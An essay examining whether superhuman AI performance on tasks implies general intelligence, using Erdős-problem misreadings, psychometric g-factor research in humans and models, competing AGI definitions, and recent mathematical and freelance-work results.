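# Does Superhuman Task Performance Imply General Intelligence? The Claim That Capability Alone Does Not Bring Task Recognition

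## What exactly is being claimed?

AI systems outperform qualified professionals on a growing number of tasks, and on a few, such as predicting how proteins fold, they outperform every human. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers disagree about whether such results amount to general intelligence, partly because the term has no agreed definition. Most people use it for competence across a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Some writers infer that a system has general intelligence once it does enough different things well. Others think no list of tasks could be long enough, because an intelligent being must also work out what a situation calls for before acting. We can call that further ability *task recognition*. Those who hold that superhuman performance is possible without it often also predict that making today's kind of network bigger will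 not produce it.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A mathematical experiment from January 2026 is a clear example, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in his papers, and Thomas Bloom has collected them in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia, an agent based on Google's Gemini model, was applied to 700 of the problems that the database labels open. It returned 212 candidate solutions. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mathematicians could judge 200 of these and found 137 wrong. The other 63 were correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 of those were correct under the intended reading.

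That leaves fifty valid proofs of statements nobody had wanted proved. Many were mathematically empty because the agent had misinterpreted a problem's loose wording or ambiguous notation.

Erdős Problem 728 has a similar history. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Read literally, it has a trivial answer. If a = n, the two products are equal, so one divides the other, and the gap is b, which can be arbitrarily large. Erdős can hardly have meant that, so a solver has to supply restrictions that the wording omits. As Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, AI first proved one version of the vaguely stated problem, participants in an online forum then worked out which version Erdős had intended, and AI proved that one too. The final theorem is that, for any ε between 0 and ½ and any positive constants C₁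 < C₂, there are infinitely many triples (a, b, n) in which a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n while the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The AI did find the proofs autonomously, but the forum participants decided what it should prove.

The final proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a check would have caught none of the fifty misreadings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a proof checker tests a proof against the statement someone has encoded, which may not be the one the problem's author had in mind.

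These results were early and not superhuman. Feng's team cautioned that the right expert could have easily settled most of the problems the system resolved, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the January proofs as low-hanging fruit. People also make this kind of mistake. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke recall that Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 as a graduate student and mentioned it to other students as a beautiful problem. Sawhney found a published solution only later, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". So people also partly lack whatever machines lack here. The example is more narrowly useful for distinguishing between doing a task correctly and doing the correct task.

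### The argument in premises

A *frame* is the set of assumptions that fixes what the problem is, which facts bear on it and what counts as success. With that word in hand, the argument runs:

1. Every score measures performance inside a frame that somebody chose beforehand.
2. General intelligence also requires recognising which frame a situation calls for, and changing the frame when it is wrong.
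3. Performing well inside a frame and recognising or changing frames are different abilities.
4. Scaling a fixed architecture (adding parameters, data or computation to a network of the same design) improves only performance inside frames.
5. Therefore superhuman scores, however many, do not show general intelligence.

The conclusion does not need premise 4. If general intelligence requires two abilities and scores measure only one, then we cannot tell from scores whether a system has the other, regardless of what scaling does. Premise 4 supports a stronger conclusion, often drawn alongside the first, that companies will not reach general intelligence by building larger versions of what they already have. A reader can consistently accept the first conclusion and reject the stronger one.

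Premise 1 looks close to a truism. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result. Contest committees take care that each problem has only one reading, which Erdős did not do with his scattered remarks. But the premise is weaker for tests that include deliberately faulty questions and award points for spotting the faults. Such a test still frames the task, but it measures the ability to question a frame. A defender can reply that the real ability is always to question whatever frame the test leaves in place. That reply makes the argument immune to evidence, and the defender can no longer cite failures on such tests in its favour.

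Premise 2 depends on which definition of general intelligence is used. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, with no unified capacity behind it, and allows that a system may combine superhuman insight with errors few humans would make. By that definition, poor task recognition counts against a system to the extent that it keeps the system from achieving goals, but does not disqualify it outright. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the answer is yes and that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

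The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and it isn't enough for that premise to mean only that doing tasks and recognising them are different abilities. Different abilities can still be correlated. A teacher who knows a pupil's spelling score, for example, can make a decent guess at their vocabulary score. If doing tasks and recognising tasks are correlated like that in machines, then high scores are indirect evidence of general intelligence. For the argument to work, machines must often be good at doing tasks without being good at recognising them. One agent misread the problem in 50 of its 63 valid proofs, which is some support for this, but it was working on a single list of unusually ill-worded problems.

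Some existing data are in tension with premise 4. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how models performed on established questionnaires on human rationality. Larger models did better, and models in general did better in concrete scenarios than in abstract ones. These results count against the view that scale improves only narrow skill. They are not decisive, though, because a questionnaire item typically states both the situation and the question, so most of the framing is already done for the respondent.

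### Where the argument comes from

This version of the argument comes from a talk at the University of Porto's *6th International Conference on Philosophy of Mind* and from online posts about the talk. The conference ran online on 4 and 5 May 2026 and in person from 6 to 8 May. The organisers had asked what contemporary AI does and does not reveal about understanding, rationality and agency, among other topics. Their public announcement lists speakers' institutions but no talk titles, so it doesn't show who made the argument.

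The ideas behind this claim are older. Riedl (2022), in *Rationality as Relevance Realization*, a master's thesis in cognitive science at the University of Vienna, tries to reconcile two schools of research on human rationality. The axiomatic school compares people's choices with formal rules for the best choice and records deviations as errors. The ecological school stresses how well simple rules of thumb fit an uncertain environment. Riedl proposes that before either approach applies, people must turn an open-ended situation into a definite problem. This difficulty is a form of the frame problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that McCarthy and Hayes first raised the frame problem as a question about how a program should handle the facts that an action leaves unchanged. Riedl, writing as annaleptikon, describes the broader version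 in *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, a post about a talk from September 2023, saying that at every moment people focus on some aspect of the world and intelligently ignore the rest.

Riedl and Vervaeke (2022), in a preprint also called *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, call the process that overcomes the frame problem "relevance realization". They treat the axioms of rationality as a cultural tool that becomes usable once this process has occurred.

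Riedl's thesis is about the rationality of people and other organisms, and the inference from AI test scores is a later addition. The thesis's closing section, on a shift towards "non-algorithmic cognition", does hint at premise 4. If recognising what matters is not algorithmic, then no trained network or any other computer program can do it, which is a much stronger claim than one about scaling.

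Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the abstract of a November 2025 talk at the Institute of Philosophy CAS in Prague, computational AI could never be general intelligence, because the nature of computation rules it out and because "intelligence" is not a theoretically tractable concept. The programme of the University of Lisbon's *Petrus Hispanus Lectures 2026* adds that every computation involves a specific task. If these claims are right, better models will never settle the question. Premise 4, by contrast, concerns what scaling does, so experiments can provide evidence about it.

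### Small worlds and large worlds

Riedl describes the step from situation to problem as turning a large world into a small one. The distinction goes back to the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the axiomatic approach much of its modern form. Savage's own illustration of a decision problem is an omelette. Somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a visitor offers to finish the job. A sixth egg lies unbroken beside the bowl, and it may be rotten. The visitor has three options:

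| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

This is a small world, because the table lists every option, every relevant state of the egg and every outcome. The choice can then be made by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the egg is good, L the loss from ruining the five eggs, and w the nuisance of washing a saucer. Breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while using the saucer has a certain loss of w, so the saucer is the better choice whenever w is smaller than (1 − p)L. A program could make this choice correctly every time, for any values, and faster than any cook.

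A large world is one in which nobody can draw up the table. Savage thought it was beyond human power even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by listing every policy and every possible state of affairs. The omelette table is complete only because its author left things out. It has no column for a power cut and no row for asking whether anybody wants an omelette. Somebody decided that these did not matter, and doing the arithmetic cannot show whether that decision was right.

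### What a fixed architecture fixes

Premise 4 seems somewhat more plausible than it should if "fixed architecture" is heard as "fixed repertoire". An *architecture* is the design of a neural network: what kinds of layers it has, how many, and which feeds into which. Engineers choose it before training. Training then adjusts the *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. The *learned procedure* is what the network with those weights does to turn an input into an output. Nobody writes this procedure down, and researchers usually understand only parts of it. The *harness* is ordinary software around the model that assembles its inputs, stores notes between steps and connects it to tools such as a search engine or a proof checker.

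Two networks with the same architecture but different weights may do entirely different things. Even with its weights frozen, a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input (in-context learning). Similarly, a laptop's processor has fixed circuits but can run programs its designers never thought of. So a fixed architecture does not by itself support premise 4. Its defenders need a reason why training could never produce weights that carry out task recognition, which is much harder to provide.

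The results on Erdős's problems came from combinations of AI systems and people. Feng's team used AI to check candidate proofs in ordinary language and narrow them down, then had human experts evaluate those that remained. For Problem 728, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system from Harmonic. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, a forum member searched the literature, and Terence Tao suggested further ideas. A critic of *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* objects to the essay's statement that language models "collaborated" with leading mathematicians, because it obscures the people who prompted and guided the models and verified and selected their output.

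The objection applies to failures too. If a proof is attributed to the whole assembly, a misreading should be as well, so the fifty misread problems do not by themselves show that the architecture is at fault. If the misreadings disappeared when someone changed only the harness, requiring the model to list the possible readings of a problem before proving anything, then the architecture would not have been the obstacle.

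### Three abilities under one name

"Task recognition" covers several abilities, and Savage's kitchen has room for all of them.

Suppose the visitor walks in and nobody explains what is cooking. The visitor sees eggs in a bowl and butter in a frying pan and concludes that it is an omelette. Flour and sugar on the scales would have meant a cake. *Task identification* is recognizing which of several familiar tasks a situation presents.

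Now suppose the cook does ask for an omelette. The visitor sees two children at the table with their coats on and makes a quick, plain omelette, though nobody said to hurry. *Goal inference* is working out a goal that nobody has stated. The task is still to make an omelette, but the visitor has inferred what would count as doing it well.

Finally, the visitor remembers that one of the children is allergic to eggs, puts the bowl aside and makes toast. This is *frame revision*, which means noticing that the task as stated is mistaken, incomplete or not the one that matters, and changing it. It overlaps with inferring unstated goals, since the visitor could be described as inferring one more, to feed the children safely. But in the allergy case the visitor must also act against something the cook actually said. A person, or a model trained to follow instructions, can be good at filling gaps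 in a request and still be very reluctant to overrule it.

People can have one of these abilities without the other. A restaurant cook may be able to identify every dish from its ingredients but never look into the dining room. A guest who can't tell omelette mixture from pancake batter may be the only person who remembers a diner's allergy.

The mathematical cases divide in the same way. Problem 397 on the Erdős list turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It called for a literature search, so attempting a new proof was a failure of task identification. Problem 728 called for goal inference, which the forum supplied. Tao then observed that the proof's method works for much larger gaps than the theorem covers, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, and so found a better question than the one posed. Problem 1041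 contained a misprint, and Sawhney and Sellke list its correction among the results of their work with GPT-5. This is a small example of frame revision involving an AI model, published two months before Aletheia's fifty misreadings.

Citing the misprint as proof that models can revise frames doesn't show how well they infer goals, and the fifty misreadings don't measure how often a model would spot a misprint. Premise 4 therefore contains three predictions, one for each ability, and any one of them could be wrong even if the other two are right.

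## Does excelling at many tasks imply general intelligence?

For people, the answer is roughly yes. Someone who does well on one mental test will probably do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as defining rare words and continuing a pattern of shapes. A school or an employer that has seen a few good results can reasonably expect more. According to the argument above, this expectation is not reasonable for machines, so we need to know what supports it in people and how much of that support applies to machines.

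### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The usual measure of this is the correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores move in perfect step, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* describes a typical case, in which 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests. The correlations between all 55 pairs of tests were positive and large. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. It also appears outside rich Western countries. Utah Valley University (UVU) reports that Warne and Burningham found a general factor in almost 97% of the data sets they examined, from 31 countries.

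When all the correlations between tests are positive, a researcher can combine a person's scores into one weighted total, called the *general factor* or *g*, that captures much of the difference between that person and others. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* estimates that *g* accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in test scores (variance measures how widely scores spread). *g* also predicts outcomes that the tests don't measure directly, including job performance and health. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used test, the parts most closely tied to *g* are generally the best predictors of school grades.

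Psychologists disagree about why people's scores on different tests correlate positively. Spearman suspected a single "mental energy". Godfrey Thomson thought that any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains how that overlap alone would produce the correlations, without a general ability. We can infer a person's scores on many tests from a few whichever explanation is right, but for a machine the explanation matters, because a machine may have neither Spearman's energy nor the human set of overlapping processes. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of IQ tests, on which language models can beat the human average. Solving the puzzles in these tests may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but we can't infer from this that it does in language models.

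### Clever people who reason badly

The correlations leave gaps even in people, and one resembles the gap that the argument alleges in machines. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that IQ tests fail to measure rationality, which they define as choosing suitable means to one's goals and fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. Their best-known example is a puzzle by Shane Frederick, in which a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, answer that the ball costs 10 pence. It costs 5 pence, because if it cost 10, the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Such students can easily do the arithmetic, but those who answer 10 pence don't notice that their first answer needs checking.

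According to Stanovich and West, scores on many tasks of this general kind correlate with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35. One failing, the habit of judging arguments by whether they favour one's own side, is almost unrelated to intelligence.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a closer connection. They gave 331 adults in and around Atlanta ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. Measurement error in single tests lowers correlations, so the researchers used *latent variables*, which estimate what several tests have in common, excluding the error specific to each. Latent rationality had a correlation of 0.54 with latent general intelligence and 0.56 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A model that fixed the correlation between rationality and general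 intelligence at 1, as if they were the same thing, fitted the data significantly worse.

If the correlation is roughly 0.55 and both abilities are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction of a person's rationality is 0.55 times their intelligence. These predictions have a variance of 0.55², or about 0.30, while actual rationality scores have a variance of 1, so psychologists say that the two abilities share 30% of their variance. The other 70% comes from differences between actual and predicted scores, which have a standard deviation of about 0.84. People two standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly the top 2%, should be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in rationality. But if the scores follow a bell curve, about one in eleven of them will be less rational than the average person.

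The 0.54 may be unreliable. On one of the four rationality tests, which covered diagnostic probabilities, people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one, and Burgoyne and colleagues left that test out of the rationality factor. The remaining factor mostly reflected a single test about probability, and on another of the tests people averaged only 0.74 correct answers out of 10. Other evidence suggests that rationality and cognitive ability are more closely related. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.695 (48% shared variance) between a short ability test and the 20-part rationality test that Stanovich's group later built. A twin study by Timothy Bates, summarised in a forum post titled *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, concluded that rationality is not a separate ability.

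Even if Stanovich is right about people, that would help the argument about machines less than it seems to. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* explains that tests of this kind mostly cover rationality in the axiomatic sense. The bat-and-ball puzzle, like the questionnaire items that researchers have given to language models, comes with most of its framing already done. So the gap between intelligence and rationality is mostly a gap in reasoning within a given frame, although failing to doubt an easy answer is related to failing to doubt a question.

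The other difficulty is that these correlations describe differences between people. The encyclopaedia article *g factor (psychometrics)* warns that it makes no sense to speak of one individual's mind as consisting of *g* and other factors. An ability that everybody has to the same degree contributes nothing to a correlation, however much people rely on it. For example, almost everyone has two legs, so the number of legs explains almost none of the variation in running speed, even though running depends on legs. If nearly all adults are good at recognising ordinary tasks, tests on adults will reveal little about how much their other achievements depend on that ability, and even less about whether a given design of neural network could learn it. The human studies do show that two abilities can be substantially correlated even though many individuals are strong in one and weak in the other.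 Only tests on machines can show how often this happens in machines.

### Machines' scores rise together too

Several groups have looked for a general factor in AI models by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks (standard tests for models) as the tests, and they usually find one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

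The general factor often looks stronger in models than in people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that it accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. But a 2023 study cited in the *ADELE technical blog* found three separate factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

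It would be odd to conclude from this figure that language models are more general than people. Ilić and Gignac thought that the similarity of their benchmarks had probably inflated it, and they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. The figure is also inflated because the sample includes models from 2019 to 2025, and later models tend to do better than earlier ones on all the tests. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size in a sample of children aged three to thirteen. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that companies work to raise their scores on known benchmarks, neither of which has a close parallel in the testing of people.

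To separate out the effect of time, Krakauer analysed each period on its own. Among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%, and a second factor appeared that seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. The last period contains only four models, too few to confirm anything, but a drop is what one would expect if abilities that had improved together were starting to improve separately.

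Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) offers two explanations for a general factor in machines. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI's general factor, which captured about half the variance, is consistent with both explanations. A much smaller second factor, the "Claudiness" of the title, slightly favors the contingent one. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were good at operating software and other multi-step tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated its investment on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at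 mathematics.

### A hundred specialists and one employee

In an extreme version of the contingent world, a company owns a hundred programs, each of which beats every human at one task. One plays chess, another finds tumours on X-rays, and a third schedules trains. A human employee reads each customer's request, chooses the right program, puts the request into the form the program accepts, and sends back the result.

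To the customers, this looks like a single service with superhuman skill at a hundred tasks. But the chess program can't recognize that somebody has sent it an X-ray. If software replaced the employee and assigned requests to programs at random, about one in a hundred would reach the right program. When a customer wants a contract translated, the employee may also notice that it expired last year and ask whether the customer still needs the translation. The programs' scores on the hundred tasks don't measure the ability to sort requests or to notice such problems.

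Suppose we look for a general factor by testing every program on all hundred tasks, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each program succeeds once and fails 99 times, so the correlation between any two tasks is −1/99, and there is no positive manifold. Now suppose engineers improve every program a little each year, and we test the whole service annually instead. All hundred scores rise together, every correlation is close to 1, and a single factor accounts for nearly all the variance, even though no two programs share any code. Much of the evidence for a general factor in AI comes from comparing successive releases in this way, so it is weaker than it looks. Analyses that compare models of the same age, as Krakauer's partly do, deserve more weight than those that span many years.

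As a point of logic, then, superhuman performance on many tasks doesn't imply task recognition. Today's language models differ from the hundred programs, however, because the same network receives the contract and the X-ray, and no employee sorts them. In Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that a model which has mastered language has an open-ended set of abilities, because people can ask it for anything. On this view, machines became general when they acquired language, years before they became very good at most things. Pocket calculators, by contrast, are superhuman but narrow.

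### Under which definitions does it hold?

The main definitions of general intelligence disagree about whether many superhuman scores add up to it.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most exact one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent, π, interacts with an environment, μ. At each step it receives an observation and a reward and then chooses an action. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's intelligence is

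Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes the same definition in words, as performance across all computable environments weighted by their simplicity.

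No term in the sum is negative, so success on any set of tasks guarantees a minimum value of Υ, but that minimum can be tiny. An agent that earns the full reward in a hundred environments whose shortest programs are 20 bits long adds only 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, to a total that can approach 1. The same success in a single environment with a three-bit program would add 0.125, more than a thousand times as much. Any simulation of a law office would need a program far longer than 20 bits, so superhuman legal drafting adds almost nothing by this measure.

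The definition builds in some task recognition. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so to score well overall it must find out from observations and rewards. An environment could even reward it for correcting a mistaken instruction. But the reward always defines success, and the agent can never question that. Also, no one can calculate Υ for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

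Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, keep the idea of an average over tasks but drop the fixed weights. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from whatever range of tasks one cares about, and they see no need to assume that a hidden trait called intelligence produces it. Inferring generality from success on many tasks is then ordinary statistics. If a system passes a hundred tasks drawn at random, we can be fairly confident that its true failure rate is below 3%, because a system with that failure rate would pass all hundred with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. This reasoning requires random sampling, but researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to grade, and companies choose which results to advertise. A hundred successes on hand-picked tasks put no limit on how often the system fails elsewhere.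 Dhar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, which is hard to reconcile with a general factor strong enough to predict everything.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat performance and generality as separate dimensions, so a system can be superhuman but narrow, or general but mediocre. They rated the best language models of the time as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI, and thought that no system had reached the next level, "Competent". Better scores on the same tasks raise a system's performance but not its generality. Excelling at many tasks therefore implies general intelligence only when the tasks cover a wide range, and then the implication is nearly true by definition.

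François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rules out this inference by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If one program becomes a chess champion after a thousand games and another after a billion, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, even if their final scores were identical. A developer with enough data can train a system to be skilled at any particular task. Without a record of the prior knowledge and experience behind each score, high scores on a hundred tasks are therefore compatible with almost no intelligence in this sense. This is why the latest version of Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-3, gives the player no instructions. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, a researcher on AI and consciousness,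 makes a similar complaint that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge beneath it, and narrow skills at the bottom. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for Google DeepMind, with ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary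 school, using tasks its developers haven't seen, and report a profile rather than a single score.

In both schemes, a superhuman result in one area can't make up for a serious weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Task recognition would depend on several faculties, including metacognition and the "cognitive flexibility" that they place under executive functions. They also say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so existing scores come disproportionately from the other faculties. The inference from those scores to general intelligence fails because there is too little evidence about the faculties that matter most here.

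Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. If one researcher weighted all the possible tasks and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56, another could choose different but equally sensible weights and get a very different number. On their account, a system that excels at a hundred varied tasks has some generality over tasks like those, but its scores are little evidence of how it would do on others. They argue that sceptics likewise prove little by pointing to a machine's bizarre errors, since people fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack general intelligence.

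Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject generality as a goal for AI and deny that people have it, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with ordinary software. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that denying people's generality confuses general with universal intelligence, since a human brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have.

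Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no learning method does best on every possible problem. This is true, but most possible problems have no pattern and nobody wants them solved. The theorem leaves open whether one method could do well on all the problems people care about, which share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can improve performance on each. They recommend building the best specialists and engineering the coordination between them, which in the imaginary company would mean replacing the employee with software. They also recommend judging progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

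Suppose the company does so, and the software sorts requests among the hundred programs perfectly. The definitions then give these verdicts on the automated service:

| Definition | Is the automated service generally intelligent? |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Hardly at all. The hundred tasks are complicated and carry almost no weight. |
| Chollet | No, because it learns nothing new until engineers add a program. |
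| Morris and colleagues | Only if the hundred tasks cover a wide enough range. Otherwise it is superhuman but narrow. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, if an educated adult has any broad ability that no program supplies. |
| Burnell and colleagues | It counts as one system, sorting software included, and gets a profile with high peaks and probably some deep gaps. |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | To a degree, which depends on how varied the hundred tasks are. |
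| Goldfeder and colleagues | No, but neither is anybody else. What matters is how fast it could master a new task. |

Every definition gives the sorting some weight, but none treats it as sufficient. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that judging whole systems is awkward because the same model becomes more or less intelligent depending on the harness around it, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator.

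### The uneven record of late 2026

AI has now solved mathematical problems that defeated every mathematician who tried them, which would have been hard to imagine when most of these definitions appeared. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, as did proofs of VP ≠ VNP from both Anthropic and OpenAI. VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.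 The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

AI agents have done less well at paid office work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as that of the professionals paid to do them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found a comparable shortfall when it tried recent models on its own staff's work.

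This unevenness is compatible with a strong general factor. A correlation reflects how models rank against one another, and a model could rank first on every test even if it proves famous theorems but fails most freelance projects. We can't use a general factor to predict what level a model will reach on a new kind of task, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether it is generally intelligent.

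The two kinds of work also differ in how fully someone has already defined the task. A famous open problem has an exact statement that specialists have studied for decades, unlike many of the loosely worded Erdős problems that Aletheia misread. A computer can also check the proof. A freelance client may describe a project in a few lines and judge the result by standards missing from the description. So the contrast is what we would expect if models were worse at recognising tasks than at carrying them out.

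The 41.3% score does not measure task recognition, though, and it does not show that the agent is subhuman by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. The index compares the agent with a different specialist on each project, and few educated adults could match all of those specialists. The results are a bigger problem for OpenAI's suggestion, reported by Musser, that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of Astra in September. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and if the index is at all representative of such work, 21% is far from "most". Scores on the index have also risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so whatever limits agents is not fixed.

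An agent can fail a project by misjudging what the client wanted, or by understanding the client perfectly but producing a clumsy drawing. Only the first kind of failure supports the claim that machines lack task recognition, and the overall percentage doesn't show how many of the failures are of that kind.

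## Do systems that excel at protein folding, legal drafting and diagnosis recognise what they are being asked?

Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people have usually solved most of a problem by the time a computer starts on it. He calls the human share of the work "anthropogenic debt". If this is right, a high score in protein folding, law or medicine is partly due to the people who set up the task, and we should expect the machine to make mistakes when a case doesn't fit the set-up.

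### How much of the work do people do?

Roitblat starts with a definition by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. A well-structured problem has a definite test for a correct solution, a known set of states between the start and the goal, and a known set of moves between states. Chess became a well-structured problem for computers once somebody thought of representing a game as a tree, with a branch for every legal move. Programs then only had to search the tree. Similarly, anyone who knows school algebra can solve E = mc² for m, but Einstein had to come up with the equation first. Problems outside games and textbooks rarely come in this form. A city that keeps flooding has to decide whether its problem is the height of its barriers, the height of its streets or the carbon in the atmosphere before anyone can calculate a solution.

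Roitblat illustrates the human contribution with Bongard problems, a set of visual puzzles from 1970. Each shows two groups of six line drawings, and the solver must say what feature all the drawings in one group share and all those in the other lack. The feature could be almost anything. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do passably well on a modified version. The network, already trained on a million images built from 24 basic shapes, was given five drawings from each group and had to choose which of two further drawings belonged with the first group. This change turned an open-ended puzzle into a multiple-choice test, and Roitblat credits most of the intelligence to Kharagorgiev.

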